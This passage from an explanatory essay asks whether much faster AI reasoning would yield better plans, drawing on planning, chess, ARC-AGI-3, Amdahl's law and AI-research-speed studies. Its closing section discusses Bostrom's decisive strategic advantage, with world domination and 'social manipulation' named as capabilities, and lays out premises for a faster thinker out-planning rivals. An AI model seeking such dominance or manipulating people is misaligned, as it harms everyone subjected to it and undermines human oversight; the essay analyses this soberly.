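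It is harder to say how much of the progress came from longer reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better than GPT-4.1 because its developers trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning. But training affects both how well and how long a model reasons, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved slightly fewer tasks. The extra length probably made up for some of the missing information, but nobody tested how many tasks it would have solved with a lower limit.

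The models also avoided much of the search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from scratch, which always works but wastes moves. Models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. They did worse in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

For tasks with exact rules, a faster language model may not be the best way to plan faster. The conventional planning programs typically needed seconds on one processor core, while the language models took far longer and used far more energy. A model can instead translate the problem into a formal planning language for a conventional program to solve. One such method raised GPT-5-mini's average on PlanBench from about 77 to 92 percent.

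### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models failed on puzzles beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and they began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively.

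The models' first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves required with ten. According to the study, this was too early to support some critics' suspicion that the models had run out of room for their answers.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but is not hard, since each move follows a simple rule. Several of the models could write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, using under 5,000 tokens. The comment describes this testing as preliminary, and the models had probably seen the program before, since it is a textbook exercise. A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution, so longer reasoning could not have solved them.

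A small, constant error rate would produce much the same collapse, because errors compound over the extra moves that each disk adds.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution, 1% error per move | Perfect solution, 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

An error rate of one or two percent would put the first mistake roughly where the study found it. It wouldn't explain the study's finding that the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got too hard for them. If a faster model also cut its reasoning short on those puzzles, the added speed would only make it stop sooner.

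These results are from 2025, and newer models can follow much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for running a lift. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step would have about a one in 35 million chance of producing a plan that long without a mistake.

### Errors in long executions

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, then measured how long the models could follow it correctly. As with errors in a world model, a slight improvement in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete.

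The errors weren't independent, though, because models made more mistakes when their context already contained some of their own, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Letting the model think reduced this effect, while using a larger model didn't. Thinking also let the model complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

The value of a serial speed-up depends on how the model uses it. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the task without a mistake is 13 percent. Doubling its speed halves the time the task takes but doesn't change that chance. But the faster model could use the time it saves to check each step. If a check takes as long as a step and catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of a perfect run rises to 82 percent, while the task takes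 no longer than it did at the original speed.

That assumes the model can recognise its mistakes. If it misunderstands a rule, it will probably make the same mistake when checking its work. Self-conditioning also makes it important to catch mistakes early and, if possible, to remove them from the text before going on.

### Search by a program and search in writing

DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of combining a language model with search. The model has 2.7 billion weights and was trained on records of chess and three other games. Given a position and a move, it can write out the next position, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. Even on randomly generated chess boards that would never occur in a real game, it was right at least 99.5 percent of the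 time.

In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to generate each new position. The model replaces the simulator, but the program still chooses which line to explore and keeps the records. If the model's output is garbled, the program discards that branch.

| Search trials per move | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 1367 |
| 100 | 1435 |
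| 250 | 1542 |
| 500 | 1592 |
| 1,000 | 1633 |
| 2,000 | 1707 |

These ratings compare only the players in the experiment. From 100 trials to 2,000, each doubling added about 63 points, similar to the gain from doubling a strong chess engine's time. The first hundred trials added only 68 points, perhaps because a small search rarely changes which move the model picks. Schultz and colleagues ran several trials at once to save time, so the table shows the effect of more computation, not strictly of a longer sequence of steps.

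In internal search, the model does the whole search itself in one answer, without an outside program. The team trained the model on search trees written out as text, and it learned to write its own tree, evaluate the positions at the bottom and carry the results back up. In one example, it first ranked the wrong move highest, then found the only winning move after looking one step further along its three top-ranked lines. 99.6 percent of its trees had the requested shape, and its rating rose as the trees got larger.

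Internal search writes the whole tree as one chain of tokens, so it would benefit directly from a serial speed-up. But the tree grows quickly with each level of lookahead. The largest trees in the test considered four moves at each of two levels, which makes 20 positions, and a third level would bring the total to 84. At that width, a model that writes 52 times as fast could add just under three levels in the same time.

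In this experiment, a chess engine supplied accurate values for the training positions, and the model had seen huge numbers of games. Most planning problems don't have these advantages. The model was also a specialist that couldn't hold a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well a general model would plan when it writes out its search.

### General models at chess

General models were poor at chess until recently. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 of them against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The reasoning models won 45 percent of their games on average. The others won less than 1 percent, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. Against a chess engine, the best model they rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached only about 758 Elo.

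The study also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. When o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, went from low to medium effort, its blunders fell from 11.2 to 4.2 percent of moves, and it found the best move 19.5 percent of the time, up from 10.8 percent. Parallel copies helped much less. Three copies of o4-mini proposing moves, with another choosing between them, did about as well as one copy at medium effort, and five copies did no better than three.

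Models have improved a lot since then. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a running list that includes models released as late as November 2026. Its ratings work much like Elo, and chess engines of known strength anchor the scale. The table shows the models with the clearest comparisons between effort settings.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
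| GPT-6 Astra | | | 1864 | 1996 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | | 623 | 1963 | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| gpt-oss-120b | | 188 | 516 | 681 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

Most of these ratings come from between 14 and 80 games, with margins of error of 100 to 200 points or more, so the small differences on the right of the table mean little, but the big jumps are real. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,200 points between low and medium effort, for about ten times the cost per game. If cost is a fair guide to the amount of reasoning, that is more than 350 points per doubling of reasoning. High effort cost about twice as much again and added nothing measurable. GPT-5.5 gained several hundred points from its first bit of reasoning and nothing measurable after that.

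The large early gains may come from fewer illegal moves rather than better look-ahead. On this list, a second illegal move forfeits the game. Gemini 3 Flash's first attempt at a move was illegal 5.4 percent of the time at low effort and 2.1 percent at medium. If those errors were independent, it would make at least two in a 40-move game 64 percent of the time at low effort and 20 percent at medium. Much of the extra reasoning may go into keeping track of the pieces, which a chess engine does automatically.

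Training can also replace reasoning altogether. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before it answers, is rated 1643 at chess, above GPT-5.6 Sol at every setting. Presumably it learned from many written chess games.

The highest-rated general model is Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, rated 2243 after only 13 games. That corresponds to roughly 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, which would be the level of a strong club player. *ChessArena* (2026) reported that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, but GPT-6 Astra and several Gemini models are now rated well above it.

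Kaggle's Game Arena, which Google DeepMind helped to set up, ranks models by having them play one another. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised over a hundred chess matches between every pair. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition in August 2025, in which the models had no tools and saw the game only as text, Chessdom reports. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at both chess and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities in which players persuade and deceive one another (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). In April, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place in chess by 101 points (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). These rankings show fast progress between generations, but they don't measure what extra speed would add, because they don't vary the length of reasoning.

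More thinking time alone doesn't make up for weaker chess judgement. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) asks for the single best move in each of 100 new positions. The two best of five human players each solved 75 percent of a sample, and the one who reported his time averaged two minutes per puzzle. When the test came out in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40 percent.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

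*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. It found some only after building five tasks for the purpose. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. The problem also rarely appeared on an older collection of tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, so model size and reasoning length seem to cause different kinds of failure.

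One likely mechanism is distraction. Suppose someone asks the ferry planner how many boats the company owns and mentions in passing that one passenger in six gets seasick. If the planner answers quickly, it ignores the seasickness figure, but the longer it reasons, the more chances it has to work that irrelevant figure into its answer.

Another is second-guessing. Suppose a model keeps rechecking its answer, and each check corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. However accurate it was at the start, its accuracy moves towards

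a / (a + b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, accuracy settles at 80 percent. A model that starts at 60 percent on hard questions improves with every check, but it gets worse on easy questions where it starts at 90 percent. A faster model reaches 80 percent sooner in both cases. The best remedy is to stop checking once the answer is probably right, as a good chess player does when only one move makes sense.

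Tasks built to trigger a failure don't show how common it is. But real planning problems are full of irrelevant details, so the effect could easily matter in practice.

Better training can remove at least some of the harm from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer, and ordinary training left accuracy erratic. When the training also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose steadily to 76.5 percent. A version with an added penalty for overthinking reached 77.1 percent, but it did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so most longer reasoning still didn't help.

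### Incoherence

A model can also become less consistent as it reasons longer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured this by asking each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into *bias*, which is how far the typical answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the answers differ from one another. It defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

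For numerical answers, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose the best ferry fare is $20, and a model's suggestions average $23 with a standard deviation of $4. The squared bias is 9 and the variance is 16, for a total error of 25, so 64 percent of the error is incoherence. The study used a similar split for multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, it compared which tests the model's code passed on each attempt.

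The longer models spent reasoning and taking actions, the more their errors came from variance. This held for several frontier models and the smaller Qwen3 models. On the programming tasks, results were less consistent when models took more actions.

The result doesn't show that making a model think for longer makes it less reliable. It relies on natural differences in length, with the task and the reasoning budget held fixed. Models tend to write more when they are struggling, so difficulty could cause both the length and the inconsistency. Incoherence is also the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If longer reasoning cut the squared bias in the ferry example from 9 to 1 and the variance from 16 to 12, total error would fall from 25 to 13, but incoherence would rise from 64 to 92 percent.

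If the errors are mostly variance, a faster model might do better to write several plans than one very long one. Averaging 16 independent fare suggestions would cut the variance from 16 to 1. Averaging doesn't work for whole plans, since combining half of one timetable with half of another may leave a boat in the wrong harbour, but the model could compare the plans and see where they differ.

### ARC-AGI-3

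ARC-AGI-3 tests planning in unfamiliar surroundings. The model plays simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that people can solve every game. Every frontier system scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

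The two scores in that title come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort.

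| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, although low effort scored worse than no reasoning. Each step above medium added less than the one before, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains typically level off as thinking time increases. The maximum-effort run also cost less, at about $26,000 compared with $50,000 for the run with no reasoning, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

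With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, partly because scores close to 100 percent leave little room for improvement. Harder games might still have shown a benefit. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with no reasoning effort and the better memory, scored 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. TNW also criticises reports, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two models used different harnesses.

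OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same.

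Kolasani and colleagues found something similar in chess tests. By default, a model had to request the board and the list of legal moves. When the researchers supplied both automatically, o4-mini's score at low reasoning effort rose from 73 to 97 percent, a bigger gain than any model made between low and high effort.

A model that has to rediscover the rules before each move would waste much of a serial speed-up on repeated work. Fixing its memory can save as much time as faster hardware. In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it finished about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter and used half as many tokens. It saved time by needing fewer steps, so this isn't a serial speed-up.

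Reasoning can also reduce trial and error. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The games suit this kind of reasoning because they are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and the patrols' movements. This was in effect a simulator and search program, and it could examine routes much faster than Astra could write about them. Astra still had to infer the rules correctly, and it wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

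## When acting and waiting take longer than thinking

A ferry planner who thinks 52 times as fast still has to wait a week to see a week's bookings. She works in *decision cycles*, in which she observes, thinks, acts and waits for the result. A serial speed-up shortens only the thinking, so its effect on the whole cycle depends on how much of the cycle was spent thinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share, and that the rest soon takes up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to decision cycles. If thinking takes a share p of the cycle and becomes k times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

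1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here 1 − p is the unchanged time for everything except thinking, and p/k is the reduced thinking time. The gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k is.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking | k = 50 | k = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 99 | 100 |

Each further speed-up saves less time, because thinking now takes up a smaller share of the cycle. If thinking took 90 percent of the original cycle, a 50-fold speed-up leaves it taking about 15 percent of the new, shorter one. Doubling the speed again shortens the cycle by less than 8 percent.

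Kwa (2026) ran an exercise at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Three METR researchers spent two hours planning their work as if they had much more capable AI agents that ran twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 in fast mode. Most estimates were that they would get three to five times as much done as with the tools of February 2026, though Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated the figure.

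Kwa also sketched a future research project that lasts 42 days and includes about eight hours of work by agents. The agents build the test in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The researchers wait ten days for access to an unreleased model and two weeks for its developer to review their findings. Even infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by less than 1 percent.

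Amdahl's formula assumes the planner does nothing useful while waiting. Kwa expects researchers to reduce this idle time by starting long experiments before they know whether they need them. Tom Cunningham, who took part in the exercise, suggested that agents could predict colleagues' comments and the results of surveys and tests, so that he could revise a report several times before sending it out. This resembles speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Guessing ahead saves time when the guess is right and mostly just wastes computation when it is wrong.

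The formula also assumes that the number of cycles stays the same. Suppose a project takes ten cycles, each with a week of thinking and a week of waiting, or 140 days. A 50-fold speed-up in thinking cuts this to 71 days. But the planner could instead think for a full day in each cycle, which gives her 50 days of thought at the old speed. If her better plans need only four cycles, she finishes in 32 days. That is more than four times as fast as before, although the formula gives a limit of two.

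### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that people who expect sudden leaps in progress overlook the time spent waiting. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes the claim that even humans could probably solve the remaining problems "given hundreds of years to think about it". A mind running 10,000 times as fast could do 300 years of thinking in 11 days. Kelly calls the belief that this much thinking would be enough to solve the problems "thinkism".

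Kelly objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything scientists have published, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but not that discoveries would arrive within days. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists his argument among the objections to a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence.

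One scenario Kelly quotes, in which an AI system solves protein folding in a few hours, has turned out to support both sides. Finding the shape of a single protein once took months of laboratory work. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

The usual reply to Kelly is that a faster thinker would design better experiments and so need fewer. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a slow-growing bacterium, and each test takes a month. A biologist who tests the compounds one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If she can mix compounds in one dish, she can test half of them together, then keep halving whichever group contains the right one, and finish in ten months.

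Designing the tests better saves her more than 40 years, but further thinking saves no more time. Nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so she needs ten tests however fast she thinks. To finish in less than ten months, she would have to find a more informative test or run many tests at once. More equipment would help her more than faster thinking, because with 1,000 dishes she could finish in a month.

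Simulation is another way to avoid waiting. Kelly expects fast simulations of cells and atoms, but notes that checking them against real cells and atoms would take as long as ever. Those checks are necessary, but a simulator that passes them can replace many later experiments. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers need several rounds of changes and tests to make it more productive, and hiring more of them can't compress those rounds into ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. This works best where scientists already know the underlying rules, because a simulator can't reveal a particle that its equations leave out.

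Faster thinking helps most in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and there is little else to wait for. It also helps in programming when automatic tests are enough, but less so when a program has to please its users. Kelly's objection applies most strongly to cell biology, drug trials and particle physics. One of the AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) added robotics and the control of fusion reactors, which need data from the physical world. The researcher thought abundant thinking might be best used to build laboratories that give faster feedback.

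### Slow corporations

AI research falls between these extremes, since its experiments run on computers but can take weeks. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland judge how much faster researchers would speed it up by first asking how much slower researchers would hold it back. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100 chips.

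| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

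Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp's staff think at ordinary human speed, SlowCorp's think 50 times more slowly, and AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times faster. The two authors guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so it should progress at least ten times as fast, and their best guess is 20 times.

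Greenblatt and Lifland think that anyone who expects slow staff to cripple SlowCorp but fast staff to do little for AutomatedCorp needs to explain what is special about human speed. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could similarly argue that researchers as fast as ours would do little for them, and they would be wrong.

The thought experiment changes the number and quality of the staff as well as their speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a serial speed-up. The 50-fold speed also includes a factor of three for working day and night and some allowance for better coordination, so the thinking is at most about 17 times as fast. Even if thinking were 50 times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's formula would give a tenfold gain only if thinking took 92 percent of the research cycle, and a 20-fold gain only if it took 97 percent. Those shares seem too high for work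 that involves long training runs, so the estimates must depend heavily on better staff, more staff, or faster thinkers needing fewer experiments.

One reader replied to *Slow corporations* that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for an ordinary training run, which takes more than a week. In the reader's view, SlowCorp would fail partly because its methods had developed for a different balance of people and chips. A fair comparison would require a SlowCorp whose whole field had developed with slow researchers, and the reader had no idea how fast such a field would progress.

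AutomatedCorp has the opposite problem, with one chip per researcher against NormalCorp's 2,500. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this worry to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the harvest but a hundred times the usual amount adds little. They doubt AI research works this way, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025 without the added power becoming useless. The same reader replied that the field had adapted gradually to that growth. AutomatedCorp might adapt quickly, though, because its staff would have so much time to think about how.

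Another critic argued that the number of experiments on models close in size to the largest ones matters most, because ideas that work on small models often fail on big ones. A researcher in the Forethought interviews gave an example of the reverse. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so experiments on small models could have missed it.

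A third reader expected the returns from thinking longer between experiments to fall steeply, because researchers learn which ideas are promising mainly by running experiments. This objection applies most directly to a serial speed-up, which adds thinking time but no new results.

In 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers about a similar case, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. They disagreed about how much improving experimental design would help. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do, while others expected large gains from avoiding misguided experiments. Their estimates of the overall speed-up from 900 times as much thinking ranged from 2 to 20 times. This range is a rough guide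 at best, because there were only five interviewees, chosen from the interviewers' own contacts.

### Computing power as the limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on the disagreement, using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power, each set to 1 for today's level. If both matter equally, the pace of progress is

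(½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is negative and computing power is fixed, extra labour raises the pace only up to a ceiling. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with thinking taking up half the cycle. In the middle column below, a 50-fold speed-up counts as 50 times the labour.

| ρ | Pace with 50 times the labour | Ceiling |
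|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 4.9 | 32 |
| 0 | 7.1 | None |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that computing power would soon hold back automated AI research. Forethought replies that such estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them think faster. The estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, so applying them to a change of several thousandfold is little more than a guess. It adds that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's own estimate is between −0.2 and 0.

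For a 50-fold speed-up alone, the choice of ρ matters less than the ceilings suggest, because moving from Epoch's figure to the most optimistic one only doubles the pace. It matters much more if labour grows further. If we count AutomatedCorp's extra staff as well as their speed, labour grows 2,500-fold, and the pace rises 5-fold at ρ = −0.4, 12-fold at −0.2 and 50-fold at 0. Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses of 10 to 20 therefore fit Forethought's range better than Epoch's figure.

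AI researchers have one advantage over biologists: their experiments are computations. Trammell points out that training runs have serial depth, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only faster technology shortens each run. Chips that let a model think faster might also run its experiments faster, reducing the time it spends waiting as well as thinking. Greenblatt and Lifland deliberately leave out this effect, which would make AutomatedCorp faster.

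### Faster coding and slower shipping

Software companies already show what happens when one stage of work speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

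The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with experience. Pull requests per human reviewer doubled. The company coped largely by having programs do more of the review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the lighter review had not caused obvious damage by April 2026.

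The bottleneck was therefore partly a choice, because a company can shorten a human stage by doing less of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a more extreme example, a firm called StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Many developers in the same study said that AI-written code had made reviewing more burdensome, and that tired reviewers could skip checks and let problems accumulate.

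Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI tools through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted the tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

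| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have been slow to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

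Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage. In the earlier formula this corresponds to ρ = −3, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law implies. But the estimate comes mainly from individual developers' public work on GitHub, so it may not hold for software that companies build for their own use. The elasticity could also rise if AI tools wrote code that needed less review or took over more of the later stages.

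Both studies measure people's output, not reasoning speed. A developer with AI tools can run several agents at once or delegate work that would otherwise never get done, so some of the extra code comes from parallel copies. A direct test of serial speed would give some teams a model's normal mode and others its fast mode, then compare how long each group took to release a product.

### Trading and StarCraft

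In some contests, a fraction of a second decides who wins. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, while a fund that follows the same index trades in New York. When the price moves in one city, the first trader to act in the other can make an almost certain profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that a typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster traders had raised the speed needed to win, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

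In high-frequency trading, a trader who is one millisecond faster can take the whole profit, but thinking more deeply helps almost not at all, because the trader only has to notice a price difference and send an order. Much of the delay comes from sending signals between cities. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example every tenth of a second. Being a few milliseconds faster would then rarely matter, so traders would compete on price.

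StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command armies in real time, also rewards speed, because the game doesn't pause while a player thinks. In matches DeepMind announced in January 2019, its program AlphaStar beat each of two professional players 5–0. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but critics noticed that its rate briefly rose above 1,000 during battles. Its commands were also more precise than a person's at that pace, so it could control individual units in ways no human could match.

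DeepMind limited a later version of AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. That version still ranked above 99.8 percent of the human players on the game's official ladder, so it didn't need superhuman bursts of action to play well. The earlier version's advantage came from acting quickly rather than thinking further ahead, since AlphaStar's network chose its actions without searching through future moves. Under the limit, faster thinking could help only by improving which actions it took and when.

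## From better plans to strategic advantage

If two ferry companies bid for the contract to carry an island's mail, only one can win it. A planner has a *strategic advantage* if she is better able than her rivals to bring about contested outcomes, such as winning this contract. She can improve her plans a great deal without gaining any advantage, because her rivals may improve theirs just as much, or the post office may prefer the company with bigger boats.

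The size of the advantage also depends on the contest. Chess programmers usually quote a gain of 70 Elo for each doubling of thinking time. At that rate, a planner who thinks 52 times as fast as an otherwise identical opponent will score about 91 points per hundred games. At 15 Elo per doubling, roughly what search added to the Stratego program Ataraxos, the same planner will score about 62.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* concentrates on a much stronger kind of lead, a *decisive strategic advantage*, in which superior technology and other resources would let the holder dominate the whole world. A company that wins the mail contract has a strategic advantage, but not a decisive one. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), a forum essay that disputes Bostrom's argument, he expects that nobody could displace the holder of a decisive advantage.

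Bostrom also treats strategising as a distinct ability, listing it among his "cognitive superpowers" beside hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation and the ability to improve AI systems. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* describes strategising as the ability to make long-term plans for distant goals. The distinction matters because a serial speed-up may not help all of these abilities equally. A programmer can test a piece of code within minutes, but a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was good.

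### How speed could produce an advantage

Faster thinking could help the ferry planner make better plans, give her more decision cycles, or let her answer a rival's move before it takes effect.

If she uses the extra time to improve her plans, she makes as many decisions as before but thinks longer about each one. The benefit depends on how much the extra thought improves each decision.

If a planner uses faster reasoning to make decisions more often, her individual decisions needn't be any cleverer than her rival's. She might change fares every day while he changes them every week, so she learns from seven results in the time he learns from one. This works only if she can learn something useful from a single day's bookings.

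Answering a rival's move in time depends on a deadline. Suppose her rival announces a fare cut w days before it starts. She needs h days of thinking at normal speed to choose a response, and a days to carry it out. With a speed-up of k, she is in time if

h/k + a < w

If a planner needs seven days to think at normal speed (h) and two to carry out the response (a), but has only five days in total (w), she takes nine days and is too late. If she thinks 52 times faster, she takes just over two days and finishes in time, so thinking faster still would gain her nothing here. If carrying out the response took six days, she would be too late however fast she thought.

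Her rival has a different defense in each case. He can match her better plans by getting better advisers, and he can give her less time to react by keeping the fare cut secret until the morning it starts. He can also decide in advance how to respond to her likely moves, as Target did with shoplifting.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that a faster thinker would out-plan everyone else needs five premises:

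1. A large serial speed-up is attainable.
2. More reasoning steps lead to better plans.
3. The improvement survives imperfect models of the world and time spent waiting.
4. Rivals cannot offset it.
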